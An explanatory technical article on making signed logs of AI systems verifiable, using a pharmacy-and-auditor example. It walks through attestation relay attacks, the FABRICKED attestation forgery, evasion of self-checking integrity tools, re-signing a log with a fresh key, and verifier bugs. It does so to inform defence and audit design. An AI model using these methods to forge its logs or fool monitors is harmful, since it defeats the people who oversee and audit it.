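A failure in the link between the key and the boot is the hardest to notice. Suppose the TEE saves its log key to disk and reloads it after every restart. On Monday, the auditor checks the device's attestation report while the device runs the tested medical model. On Tuesday, the pharmacy restarts it with a cheaper model, and the device keeps signing with the saved key. Every signature still matches Monday's report. Creating a new key and a new report at each start prevents this, as does encrypting the saved key so that only the approved software can recover it.

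Even the full set of ties has a limit. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an internet draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), states that AMD's firmware signs the free field in its reports without interpreting it. The signature therefore doesn't show how the software generated the key, how random the key is, or whether anyone else has a copy. The auditor can learn those things only by reading the source code behind the measurement M, and that code may depend on faulty hardware. On some AMD Zen 5 processors, a built-in random number instruction could return poorly random values while signalling success. If a program generates its signing key from such values, an attacker may be able to guess the key without touching the machine.

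### Diverted and relayed connections

The binding problem has led to real vulnerabilities in attested TLS. TLS encrypts most internet connections, and the attested version adds an attestation report so that the client knows which software is at the other end. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Separate but Together* that the client needs a guarantee that the encrypted channel ends inside the TEE. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that a valid identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

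*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) distinguishes three attacks that exploit weak ties. In a replay attack, the attacker presents an old report from the right machine. In a diversion attack, the attacker has the attestation key of a machine anywhere in the world and redirects the connection to that machine. In a relay attack, the attacker passes the client's challenge to a genuine machine and presents the fresh, genuine answer as its own.

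Sardar, Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet analysed the relay attack in a paper accepted for the ESORICS 2026 security conference. They studied systems that deliver the report during the TLS handshake, the exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, they tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection:

- the client's TLS nonce
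- a separate attestation nonce from the client
- the early exporter, a value that the two sides derive early in the handshake
- the server's public key
- the attestation nonce with the early exporter
- the attestation nonce with the server's public key
- the attestation nonce, the early exporter and the server's public key together

None of the seven prevented relaying. The attack on a system that binds the report to the server's public key shows why. The attacker first extracts the short-lived private key that the genuine server uses for TLS. When a client connects to the attacker and sends a nonce, the attacker forwards it to the genuine server and gets back a report with the correct nonce, public key and software measurement. The attacker passes the report to the client and completes the handshake with the stolen key. Every check passes, so the client encrypts its data to the attacker.

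Binding the report to the keys that protect the data would help, but TLS 1.3 derives those keys from the handshake messages. Those messages include the report, so it can't contain a value computed from the keys. Sardar therefore recommends attestation after the handshake, when both sides can derive a value unique to the finished session. A relay attacker has one session with the client and another with the genuine server, and the two sessions have different values. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attack on this approach, but work on a formal proof was still under way.

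The vulnerability is CVE-2026-33697, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Its official record, MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), covers only the Cocos AI system for confidential computing. The record lists physical access, transient-execution attacks and side channels (leaks through a processor's speculative work, timing or power use) as ways to extract the TLS key. No patch existed when the record appeared in March, and an attached US government assessment listed no exploitation.

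SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* makes the problem seem wider by mixing diversion with relaying and mentioning the CVE alongside products from Meta and Edgeless Systems. Those products do use one of the seven bindings, and Edgeless published its own advisory in July. Sardar and colleagues considered both still vulnerable in September. By then, another vendor, Privasys, had moved to attestation after the handshake, and one affected internet draft had been withdrawn by its authors.

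The attack starts with a stolen key, and a TEE that leaks keys has already partly failed. *TEE Anchor* (2026) starts from this point and adds a second endorsement, in which an organization vouches that the machine belongs to it and is located where physical attacks are infeasible. This would rule out diversion to a compromised machine elsewhere, and *TEE Anchor* argues that it also counters relaying. The argument is sound for physical theft, but it doesn't cover a key that leaks through a software side channel or bad random numbers. In those cases, a binding to the finished session is still useful.

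For a signed log, relaying does its damage when the auditor learns the device's key. She usually reads the records long after the connection has closed, and relaying a report that names the log's public key doesn't let the relayer sign under that key. But suppose she connects to the device on the counter to learn its key, and it passes her challenge to an attested machine in the back office. She receives a genuine report and key from the wrong machine. The pharmacy can then feed the back-office machine carefully chosen questions and have it sign the answers, while unattested software answers customers at the counter. Attestation after the handshake stops the counter device from posing as the end of her connection, but the device can still forward the whole connection unchanged. She also has to establish which physical machine she is talking to, for example by matching the chip identifier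 in the report with one she recorded when she inspected the device.

### Who can still forge

In the following table, forging means making a signature outside the named device that the verifier accepts as the device's own.

| Trust root | What the verifier holds beforehand | Can a stranger forge? | Can the operator forge? | Who else can forge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed key | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
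| Key accepted on first contact | Nothing at first, then the remembered key | Only at first contact | Yes, by choosing the key shown first | Whoever controls the first connection |
| Key enrolled by the operator | The operator's authority key | No | Yes | A thief of the authority key |
| Key endorsed by the hardware maker | The maker's root key | No | Only with a key extracted from a chip | The maker, its key-loading staff, a thief of its signing key |
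| Key on an industry trust list | The current list | No | If it holds the key itself or obtains a false certificate | Any listed authority, the list's keeper |

Critics object that hardware roots only move trust to a manufacturer. A chip maker can certify a chip that doesn't exist, a government can order it to, and outsiders can't inspect most of the firmware. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has said that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements of digital sovereignty. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes vulnerabilities and a lack of security certifications, but credits the technology with significant extra protection.

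The objection is correct that the auditor must now trust the chip maker. But the log is supposed to show the pharmacy's conduct, and the chip maker has no stake in whether the device answered 4 grams or 8. The pharmacy can forge entries alone with an operator-enrolled key, whereas a maker-endorsed key forces it to get the maker's help, steal from the maker or attack the chip. The auditor can limit the maker's power further by accepting only chips she has examined, or by also requiring an endorsement from an independent organization, so that a false certificate from the maker is no longer enough.

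The reply depends on the maker and the operator being different parties. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own AI services on them. If the certificates for these chips lead only to Google's root, they give an auditor of Google's logs no more protection against Google than an operator-enrolled key does. In that case, the auditor would need an endorsement from a party other than Google.

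## Self-checks: what a device can show about its own log

A safeguard gives little protection against the party that controls it, as Google's position as both chip maker and operator illustrates. This applies to the program that checks a log as much as to the key that signs it. A self-check is a check of the log by the device, or by anything else under the same party's control. The distinction depends on who controls the checker, not where it runs. If the auditor copies the pharmacy's verification script and list of keys to her own laptop, the pharmacy still decides what passes. But a chip inside the pharmacy's device may be beyond the pharmacy's control.

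### What a self-check is good for

The pharmacy has good reasons to run its script every night. If a disk fault changes one character of record 3, the script finds the damage by morning, when a backup probably still exists and the staff remember the day. An auditor might not notice for weeks. The script also detects changes by anyone who can edit the file but can't use the device key, such as a temporary employee. Checking five hashes and five signatures takes almost no computing time. The script needs no network connection, and the customers' questions about their medicines stay in the shop.

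Self-checks have helped detect real intrusions. Ivanti sells gateways that employees use to connect to their company's network, and supplies an Integrity Checker Tool that looks for altered files on the gateways. Intruders began exploiting a new flaw in the gateways in December 2024. According to Google Cloud, Ivanti and its customers identified the compromise from signs provided by this tool and other security monitoring.

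### The circularity argument

None of this helps an auditor who suspects the pharmacy itself. The case against relying on its self-check has five steps:

1. The operator can change any software on the device.
2. The checker is software on the device, or elsewhere under the operator's control.
3. The operator can therefore make the checker report "pass" for any log.
4. An honest operator's checker also reports "pass" if the log is intact.
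5. A result that is equally likely from an honest and a dishonest operator is no evidence of which one the auditor is dealing with.

Step 1 holds for almost any computer whose owner has administrator rights, unless it relies on a component built to resist its owner. Step 3 doesn't require changing the checker, because the original script accepts a log that the operator has rewritten and re-signed.

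Step 5 is a consequence of Bayes' rule:

odds(honest | pass) = odds(honest) × P(pass | honest) / P(pass | dishonest)

If both probabilities are close to 1, the odds don't change. Suppose that of 100 logs, 80 are intact, 10 have been damaged by accidents or outsiders, and 10 have been rewritten and re-signed by the operators. The script rejects the 10 damaged logs and passes the other 90. The share of logs forged by operators rises from one in ten before the check to one in nine among the logs that pass. But the ratio of intact to forged logs is still eight to one, so the check helps the auditor rule out damage but not forgery by the operators.

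In practice the two probabilities differ a little, because some dishonest operators edit an answer, forget to update the hashes and fail their own check. A "fail" is more informative than a "pass", because a dishonest operator would normally hide a failure, though one who wants to get rid of an awkward log might fake a disk fault to cause one.

A compromised device raises the same difficulty even when its owner is honest, because an intruder with enough control can do whatever the owner could. This happened with Ivanti's gateways in early 2024. TechTarget reported that Ivanti released an external version of its checker that January, after attackers had manipulated the built-in one. In February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued the warning *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*. CISA's investigators had found web shells, small programs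 that give an intruder remote control, on gateways where neither version of the checker found mismatched files. The intruders had overwritten files and altered timestamps to return the devices to a "clean state". CISA warned of a false sense of security and added that if a device's software can modify the tool that validates it, the only way to establish a root of trust is to send the device back to its manufacturer.

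Ivanti replied that a technique CISA had demonstrated in its laboratory does not work in live environments, but the incident investigations concerned real gateways. Ivanti also said that the checker remains useful alongside other tools. This is fair, and CISA itself still advised customers to run the newest external version. But the tool's later success also gave attackers a reason to work around it. The Record describes malware that evades the checker by fraudulently signing its manifest, the list of files the checker relies on. An operator could evade a log's self-check in much the same way, by rewriting the log and signing it again.

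### A test with 500 trials

A test of a log can use the wrong adversary and still produce an impressive number. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, designs a record of who allowed a halted AI agent to resume. The agent's software gathers evidence about the halt, a named person adds a decision and signs both parts, and the software appends the result to a log. Each entry carries an HMAC computed with a secret key K:

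t_i = HMAC(K, i || m_i || t_{i-1})

where m_i is the signed record and t_{i-1} is the code from the previous entry.

Fernandez made logs of ten entries and tampered with them in five ways, 100 times each: changing a field in a middle entry, deleting the middle entry, swapping the first two entries, replacing a code with random characters, and forging the first entry's code and copying the forged value into the next entry. The checker detected all 500 edits. The last kind is the most sophisticated, since it keeps the link between the two entries consistent, but it fails because the attacker can't compute a valid code for the forged entry without knowing K.

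This is good evidence that the program works as designed. In another of Fernandez's tests, 16 threads wrote 50 entries each to one log at the same time, and all 800 entries passed, so the checker also seems not to raise false alarms under load. But repeating the same edit 100 times adds little, because the result is the same each time unless the code has a bug, so the 500 trials are closer to five independent ones. Their detection rate also doesn't show whether the checker would catch an attacker who has K, which the program needs to append entries. Fernandez does consider an intruder who controls a process in the system, and argues that this intruder can't forge a person's signature, but the tampering tests don't give that intruder the log's key.

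In the table below, the results for an attacker with K follow from the formula and not from any test.

| Tampering | Attacker without K | Attacker with K |
|---|---|---|
| Change a field in a signed record | Detected in all trials | Chain passes, the person's signature fails |
| Delete a middle entry | Detected in all trials | Chain passes after renumbering |
| Swap two entries | Detected in all trials | Chain passes after renumbering |
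| Cut off the end of the log | Not tested, but the remaining chain passes | Chain passes |

In Fernandez's design, the people's signatures limit the damage because the operator's software can't produce them, but the software can still remove an embarrassing decision without a trace. The pharmacy's log has no second signer, so every edit in the table would pass if the pharmacy used the device key. A more relevant test would give the attacker the logging key and control of the checker. Results can then be very different. In another experiment, a self-kept chain passed all 28 falsified runs.

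### Fabricked

A self-check can also give a false result because of a fault in the hardware beneath it. AMD's SEV-SNP isolates virtual machines from the host that runs them. When SEV-SNP starts, a security processor on the chip sets up a table that determines which software may access each page of memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, USENIX Security 2026) showed that a malicious host could prevent this setup using software alone, and that SEV-SNP would still report successful initialisation. The host could then read and change a virtual machine's memory.

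The host could also forge attestation. In the demonstration, the virtual machine ran a modified image, but its attestation report contained the measurement of the original. The attack worked every time. The operator of a signed log could use this to run an untested model while the auditor received a genuine AMD signature on the measurement of the tested one. If the virtual machine held the log's signing key in memory, the operator could also copy the key.

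AMD's advisory *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (14 April 2026) rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and notes that the attacker needs administrative privileges on the machine. The operator of a signed log already has those privileges, so this requirement would not stop them. AMD's own threat model also treats the host's start-up firmware as untrusted.

The host's firmware is supposed to lock certain settings during start-up, and the immediate cause was that the security processor did not verify that it had done so. Schlüter and colleagues propose that the processor verify the lock, or apply the lock itself, and then rebuild its map of the machine's memory. They also recommend correcting how the hardware handles the processor's memory requests, but can't tell whether that would need a new generation of chips.

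The ETH researchers reported the flaw in August 2025, and AMD released firmware fixes for four series of server processors in November and December. The researchers had tested only a server with Zen 5, the newest generation, and AMD's summary mentions only Zen 5 products. But the fixes also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* suggests that this means the flaw affects more than Zen 5.

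The fix also helps an outside verifier, who can require attestation reports to show at least the minimum firmware version that AMD lists for each processor series. Because the attestation key depends on that version, an unpatched machine should not be able to pass as a patched one. A verifier who enforces the minimum no longer depends on the machine's own report that it started correctly. She still has to follow new disclosures, since *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack on SEV-SNP through the same internal connections of the chip.

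### A separate process, a kernel logger, a secure chip

Some designs move the logger or the checker away from the AI system while keeping it in the same machine. Whether this makes it independent depends on the suspect. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, distinguish a faulty application, where the owner is well-intentioned but someone else has compromised the software, from a faulty operator, where the owner is the one cheating. They consider five places to put a small trusted log:

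| Where the trusted log runs | Holds if the application is faulty | Holds if the operator is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| A separate service from a trusted provider | Yes | Yes |
| An isolated process on the same machine | Yes | No |
| A separate virtual machine | Yes | No |
| The hypervisor that runs the virtual machines | Yes | No |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the pharmacy's stock-ordering agent starts misbehaving. If a separate process records its actions and the agent can't gain administrator rights, the agent can't alter the log. This is an improvement over letting the agent write its own log. However, the pharmacy's administrator can still stop the recording process, replace it or use its key.

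A logger in the operating system's kernel is harder for the agent to bypass, because file and network operations go through the kernel. It also survives a takeover of ordinary programs. But the administrator can install a different kernel, so the logger is no better than the separate process against the pharmacy. A TEE can protect a virtual machine from the operator if the hardware works as intended.

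A secure chip can protect the log from tampering by the pharmacy even when it sits on the pharmacy's counter, but much depends on what the chip will sign. An ordinary TPM that holds the device key will sign the hash of a record with 8 grams in it today, and the hash of a record with 4 grams in the same position tomorrow. The pharmacy can't steal the key, but it can replace a record by having the chip sign a new one. To prevent this, the chip has to keep track of what it has already signed and reject any record that conflicts with it.

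### A log inside the trusted part

Attested append-only memory (A2M) is a trusted component with that kind of memory. It holds one or more numbered logs and has no command for replacing an entry. When the device appends a value x at position n, the component extends a hash chain of its own:

d_n = h(n || x || d_{n-1})

On request, the component signs a statement about a given entry, or about the last one.

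The pharmacy's device would append the hash of each of its five records. The auditor sends a nonce and asks for a statement about the end of the log. The component signs the nonce together with the number 5, the last value and d_5. She then recomputes d_5 from the records in the pharmacy's file. If the pharmacy has changed the third answer, her result won't match the signed d_5, and the pharmacy can't get the component to sign a different one. If it has left out the last two records, the file contains only three, but the signed number is 5. She doesn't need a copy from an earlier visit because the component has kept one.

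Chun and colleagues sought to prevent equivocation, in which a machine sends conflicting messages to different parties. Standard protocols for replicated services need four machines to tolerate one that sends arbitrary false messages. If each machine has an A2M component, three are enough, because a faulty machine can no longer support two conflicting histories. In tests of a network file system, the three-machine version ran about 4 percent slower than the standard protocol. These tests used a software version of the component, which would not resist a malicious operator.

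### A counter and a key

A chip that stores whole logs needs a lot of protected memory. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduces the trusted part to little more than a key and a counter that never goes down, so the log itself can stay on the pharmacy's ordinary disk.

To log a record, the device sends the chip the record's hash and a new counter value c', which must be at least as high as the current value c. The chip returns

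a = Sign(chip identity, counter identity, c, c', h(record))

and sets its counter to c'. Each signed statement for a new record covers the interval from c to c', without c itself. No two such intervals on the same counter can overlap, so the chip never ties two records to the same position.

For the pharmacy's five answers, the counter moves from 0 to 5 in steps of one. The statement for the third answer covers the step from 2 to 3 and includes the hash of the record with 8 grams. If the pharmacy later wants a record with 4 grams in that position, it needs another statement for the step from 2 to 3. The counter is already at 5, so the chip can't issue one, even for someone with full administrator access to the computer.

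The auditor asks for a statement that contains her nonce and leaves the counter unchanged, which shows her that the current value is 5. She then requires statements that cover every step from 0 to 5. A missing record leaves a gap. A power cut could also leave a gap if it happened after the chip advanced its counter but before the device saved the statement. The chip therefore keeps its most recent statements so that an honest operator can recover them.

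Levin and colleagues also show that the trusted part can hardly be smaller. A chip that signs n messages without contradicting itself must distinguish n situations, which takes at least log2(n) bits of memory, or 20 bits for a million answers. With fewer, the chip would have to sign two different messages in the same internal state, and a dishonest owner could exploit the repetition. They rebuilt A2M on their counter and ran the system on trusted hardware that was already on sale.

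### When a chip counts as an outsider

The chip is independent of the pharmacy only if someone else made it and vouches for its key, and if the pharmacy can neither change its program nor reset its counter. The auditor must also verify the chip's signed statement with her own software. If she relies on a pharmacy script that queries the chip and prints "pass", the result is still a self-check. She also needs to establish in advance which chip and counter the log must use. Otherwise, the pharmacy could build a cleaner log with a second chip or a new counter on the same chip.

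Even then, the chip can independently confirm only the order and number of the records and that nobody has replaced one. Like any signing chip, it will sign false records as well as true ones, and its counter doesn't advance for an answer that the device never submits.

The chip's independence also depends on how much it needs from the machine around it. TrInc keeps its counter and key inside the chip, and its answers depend only on the chip's own state. It needs the computer only to carry messages, for which a USB port is enough, and the computer cannot obtain a false statement by tampering with them. AMD's security processor also came from a party other than the operator, but it kept its protection table in the server's main memory, and the host's firmware controlled part of the route to that memory. The host could therefore obtain a report that setup had succeeded when it had never taken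 effect.

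## External verification: what has to be independent

Unlike a self-check, external verification is done by another party, using code, keys and comparison data that the operator does not control. Moving the pharmacy's script and keys to the auditor's laptop does not make the check external, so the auditor needs her own procedure.

### A sound verification script

Suppose the auditor arrives with a program of her own, the device's public key, the chip maker's root certificate, and a checkpoint that a third party has kept since the morning of the five answers. The pharmacy gives her the log. Her program then takes seven steps:

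1. Parse each record and convert it to canonical form, the one agreed sequence of bytes for that record.
2. Recompute each hash from the record and the previous hash, and compare it with the stored one.
3. Take the device's public key from the auditor's own files, not from the log.
4. Check each signature with that key.
5. Check that the key's certificate leads to the maker's root and that the maker has not revoked it.
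6. Compare the log's length and latest hash with the checkpoint.
7. Report the result of every check, including each one that the program could not run.

Besides the order of the fields, canonical form fixes the spacing and the boundaries between fields. If the device joined the question "Maximum daily dose?" to the answer "Not 8 grams" without marking the boundary, someone could move the word "Not" into the question and leave "8 grams" as the answer without changing the hash. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a draft format for recording whether an agent may use a tool, avoids the same ambiguity in policy files by hashing each file separately. Joining the files "ab" and "c" would give the same text as joining "a" and "bc".

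The program should count any line it can't parse as a failure at that position. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), another draft format, forbids verifiers from skipping such lines, because the format is meant to expose events such as the insertion of an unsigned line into a log.

To build the chain, Sahu hashes each line of the file byte for byte, including the signature, so a program can check the links without canonicalising anything. Farley hashes the canonical form of the whole signed record. In both formats, re-signing an old record with a different key breaks the link from the next record. Sahu's signature doesn't cover fields that the format doesn't define. Only the hash stored in the next line protects them, so an extra field in the last record has no protection until another record follows it.

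In step 5, the program has to distinguish old evidence from an expired permission. Farley recommends a 24-hour limit for a receipt used as a current permission, but no limit for an audit of past events. A program that applied the 24-hour rule to the pharmacy's log would reject all five records. How a revocation affects older records is harder to settle, because it depends on when the device signed them.

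If the auditor has no network connection and nobody kept a checkpoint, her program can still complete the first four steps. It should report that it did not check for revocation or compare the latest hash, because a check that did not run is not a pass, as in AIREP. Farley likewise forbids a verifier from calling a log complete without an outside commitment to the number of records and the last hash. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, points out that in the extreme case, a verifier with an empty list of keys can follow the draft correctly and still authenticate nothing.

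### Five answers and a fresh key

Suppose the pharmacy wants to replace all five answers. It uses an office laptop to make a new key pair (private key k', public key p') and write five harmless records. The laptop chains the records as the device would and signs their hashes, h'_1 to h'_5, with k' to produce signatures s'_1 to s'_5.

The pharmacy puts the records, hashes, signatures and p' into one file and sends it to the auditor with the usual verification script, which reads the public key from the top of the file. Every hash matches and every signature is valid under p', so the script prints "pass" five times.

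The pharmacy did not need the device key or an altered script to produce the file, and anyone with a laptop could have produced the same one. A forger can also copy the real key's identifier into the file, so a script that displays this identifier next to "signature valid" makes the forgery more convincing.

Taking the public key from outside the file defeats the forgery. With the device's real public key p, the check Verify(p, h'_1, s'_1) fails, and so do the other four. Other changes to the procedure have different effects, and the results depend on which key the forger used:

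| The auditor's only change | Log re-signed with a fresh key | Log re-signed with the device key |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the pharmacy's script on her own laptop | Passes | Passes |
| Writes her own script, but reads the key from the file | Passes | Passes |
| Uses the device's public key from her own files | All five signatures fail | Passes |
| Compares h_5 with a copy held elsewhere | Differs | Differs |

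The outside copy of h_5 exposes both forgeries, but only if someone recorded it before the pharmacy rewrote the log. It also doesn't show which machine produced the log. If the pharmacy had used the laptop from the first morning, the copy would match the laptop's log. With the device's public key, the auditor could detect that substitution even in a log they had never seen before.

Farley added a rule against this forgery after a public stress test showed that the previous draft didn't prevent it. Verifiers must now reject a key that arrives inside the receipt unless an independent source confirms it. Software may offer an option to accept such keys during a transition, but it must be off by default and display a warning. Farley also recommends that the verifier report where it got the key, which would let the auditor spot the problem in the pharmacy's script immediately.

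Sahu includes the public key in every receipt, and the last step of verification is to compare it with a key obtained independently. The earlier steps show only that the log is consistent and that its author held some private key. Sahu also describes a web page that works offline and contains both the receipts and the code to check them. This helps a reader who has no software, but the sender supplies both the records and the checker. Unless the reader compares the key with one from another source, the pharmacy could send the fresh-key forgery as a single file that passes its own checks.

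### Code, keys, comparison data, machine and interests

Independence from the operator has five parts, and a dishonest operator may need control of only one.

If the pharmacy supplies the verification program, it can print "pass" without opening the log. The auditor can guard against this by reading the source code, provided she then builds and runs the version she read. Having someone else write a second program from the specification is better still, because it also tests the specification. If the same person writes the signer and the verifier, both can contain the same misreading and still agree. Michael Msebenzi wrote a second program for an earlier version of Farley's draft and found that its sections contradicted each other about which bytes the signature covers. The draft also didn't say where in the record the link to the previous receipt belongs.

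Who wrote the verifiers is therefore more informative than how many there are. Sahu reports four independent implementations, but two of the entries concern the same command-line program, and another is the self-checking web page. Sahu names no outside author for any of them. Farley's reference verifier has no runtime dependency on ScopeBlind, the company behind the main signing software, but Farley, who wrote the verifier, works at ScopeBlind.

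The auditor needs to know that the pharmacy can't choose which key she accepts. Two different keys may belong to the same party, since the pharmacy can make as many as it wants. Farley discusses this problem for supporting statements, in which another authority confirms, for example, that an agent had the right to use some data. The verifier may count such a statement as independent only if the authority signed it, the authority's key came from outside the receipt, and the signature is valid. The verifier must also have separate grounds to believe that the key belongs to someone outside the signer's control. Without that last condition, the pharmacy could confirm its own records under another name.

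Comparison data has to leave the pharmacy before the pharmacy has a reason to change the log. If the pharmacy emails the auditor a checkpoint the evening before her visit, the log is protected from then on, but the pharmacy could have rewritten the third answer that afternoon. The commitment also has to be stored apart from the receipts because, as Farley points out, anyone who can delete the receipts can also delete a commitment stored beside them. To support the claim "our logs are complete and tamper-proof", Zhao asks for a check against keys and a checkpoint that are both held by another party, and for a separate test of completeness. Even this evidence supports only the claim that the log is unaltered, not that nobody could alter it.

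The auditor should copy the log file and check it on her own laptop, because a program depends on the computer that runs it. If she runs her own program on the pharmacy's computer, the operating system can give it a clean copy of the log while the pharmacy keeps a different one, or change the result on the screen. If she uses a verifier that runs in her browser, whoever operates the website controls the code and could serve her a different version on each visit.

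Independence of interest is the hardest kind to test. An auditor who depends on the pharmacy for work may use the right code, keys and data but keep quiet about a failure, while an insurer that wants to avoid a payout may have an interest in finding one. Publishing the file, key and checkpoint lets others catch a false report, because anyone who runs the same correct program on them gets the same result. Repeating the calculation doesn't show that these were the right inputs, however. That depends on testimony, such as a third party's claim to have received a certain hash on a certain morning, or an auditor's account of which key she saw when she inspected the device.

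### Faults in verifiers

An independent verifier can still have a bug, and some bugs make the right public key useless. A flaw in Java, CVE-2022-21449, made it accept blank signatures in ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). For a message with hash z, the verifier computes a point

R = (z/s)G + (r/s)Q

where G is a fixed point on a curve and Q is the public key. It accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of R equals r. Before this, it must reject any signature in which r or s is zero, and Java versions 15 to 18 left out that check. When both numbers were zero, Java's arithmetic turned both multipliers into zero, so G and Q dropped out. The resulting x-coordinate was also zero and matched r. A blank signature therefore passed for every message and every public key. Oracle fixed the flaw in April 2022. An auditor with an affected version could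 have brought the device's real key and still accepted five invented answers.

Two verifiers can follow the standard for Ed25519, the signature scheme in Farley's and Sahu's drafts, and still disagree about whether a signature is valid. The standard, RFC 8032, describes one equation for checking a signature and permits a stricter one. In the first, the verifier multiplies every term by 8, which removes certain small components that the second leaves in place. Ordinary signatures satisfy both equations, but someone who holds the private key can construct one that satisfies only the first. The pharmacy could then have a record that passes the insurer's program and fails the regulator's, and dispute whichever result it dislikes. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance on which equation to use.

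Canonicalisation causes similar disagreements. Farley relies on RFC 8785, a standard way of writing data in JSON, the text format that most of these logs use. RFC 8785 sorts field names by their 16-bit units, whereas Sahu sorts the names inside a record's details by character number. The two orders agree for ordinary letters, but RFC 8785 puts an emoji before a full-width Latin letter and Sahu's order puts it after. A program that used the wrong order would report tampering in a log that nobody had altered. Programs can also write the same decimal fraction differently, so Sahu advises using whole numbers of a smaller unit. The pharmacy would record 500 milligrams instead of 0.5 grams.

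Differences that let the same bytes be read in two ways are more dangerous. Suppose the third record contains two fields called "answer", one with the value 8 grams and the other 4 grams. Some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the signature check uses one parser and the display uses another, the auditor may see an answer that the verifier never checked. Her program should reject records with repeated field names.

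A January 2026 flaw in Cosign, a tool for signing and verifying software, shows how a verifier can mishandle evidence from outside the operator. The evidence came from Rekor, a public log of software signatures that Farley has tested as a place to register receipts. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026), Cosign could accept a file with a valid Rekor entry even if the entry referred to a different file, signature and key. An attacker who had stolen a developer's signing key could attach any genuine entry to a malicious program. Cosign would accept the program, and the developer would have no matching entry in Rekor to reveal the theft. The equivalent mistake at the pharmacy would be to accept a properly signed checkpoint from another device's log.

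With default settings, the flaw affected Cosign 2 but not Cosign 3, as Docker's *CVE-2026-22703* explains. The developers had fixed the problem before, but a later reorganisation of the code brought it back. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) lists 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 as the corrected versions.

A verifier's developers should therefore keep a permanent set of files that it must reject, and test it on them after every change. In Sahu's example, the user's name is changed from "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two records, and the verifier must report a bad signature at line 1 and a broken link at line 2. Farley provides examples with the key inside the receipt in several forms. Tests for the pharmacy log's verifier should also include a blank signature, a repeated field name and a checkpoint from the wrong device.

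### What drafts and rules require

The formats by Farley, Sahu and Toraman are individual internet drafts from August 2026, which the IETF has not endorsed. A fourth draft has gone further. The IETF working group on the identities of software services adopted Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, in September, and its successor is known as AIMS. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act makes logging a legal requirement for high-risk systems. These texts differ in how much they require about the key, the check and the comparison data:

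| Text | Whose key? | Whose check? | Whose comparison data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | The issuer's, obtained outside the receipt | Anyone with the public key | None required |
| Sahu | The signer's, matched to a key obtained independently | Anyone, without a network | None required, except to detect a missing end |
| Toraman | The issuer's, from the verifier's own list | Anyone with the public key | An optional checkpoint and an optional outside log |
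| AIMS | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | Left to the organization | Left to the organization, with a clause on third-party access | Left to the organization |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The three receipt drafts offer "offline verification", meaning a verifier can check a receipt without contacting the issuer. This helps an auditor who doesn't want to depend on the pharmacy's server. It also suits isolated sites, which is Sahu's stated reason for not requiring an outside log. But the fresh-key forgery works offline as well, and a log that the pharmacy re-signs with the real device key passes every check that Sahu requires. Sahu states that nothing in the format detects such re-signing.

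Farley recommends that issuers publish their keys at a fixed address on their own websites. This separates the key from the receipt, but the pharmacy still controls which key is published. A web certificate shows that the site belongs to the pharmacy, but not that the published key is the one in the chip on the counter, so the pharmacy could publish the laptop's key instead. The draft's alternative, a key that the verifier stored earlier, protects the auditor better, provided she got it from the maker or from the device itself.

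Toraman comes closest to providing independent comparison data. An outside service can register a receipt and return signed proof of registration. Registration is optional, and Toraman's own software does not yet produce everything it requires. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the service shows everyone the same log.

AIMS says that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident" and leaves their retention to each deployment's security policy. That section of the July text by Kasselman and colleagues does not mention an outside key, checker or checkpoint. The pharmacy could arguably meet the requirement by storing a hash chain on its own disk, with no copy of the latest hash elsewhere. The required fields include the requested action and the decision but, as Zhao observes, not the details that determine the action's effect. A log could record that the pharmacy's agent had permission to order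 stock without recording whether it ordered 50 packs or 500.

Other drafts propose ways to fill in what AIMS leaves open. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) describes a signed record that commits to the exact request before the agent sends it, and a second record that commits to the request it sent. Comparing the two would reveal any change to the request, as with AIREP's hashes of the authorized and executed actions. A separate audit architecture at the IETF includes independent third-party logging as an option.

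ISO/IEC 24970 deals mainly with which events to log and why. Its draft requires an organization to identify its own integrity and confidentiality requirements. The draft lists integrity checking among the activities that logging "can include", so its general clauses don't oblige the pharmacy to let anyone else check the log. In June 2026, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the standard had reached its final draft but was not yet finished. DIN, the German standards body, now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

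Compliance with ISO/IEC 24970 would not by itself establish compliance with the AI Act. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, says a separate European standard, EN 18229-1, is intended for that purpose. EN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for help with logging. According to Smith, companies that follow such a European standard are presumed to comply with the law, but EN 18229-1 was also still a draft in June.

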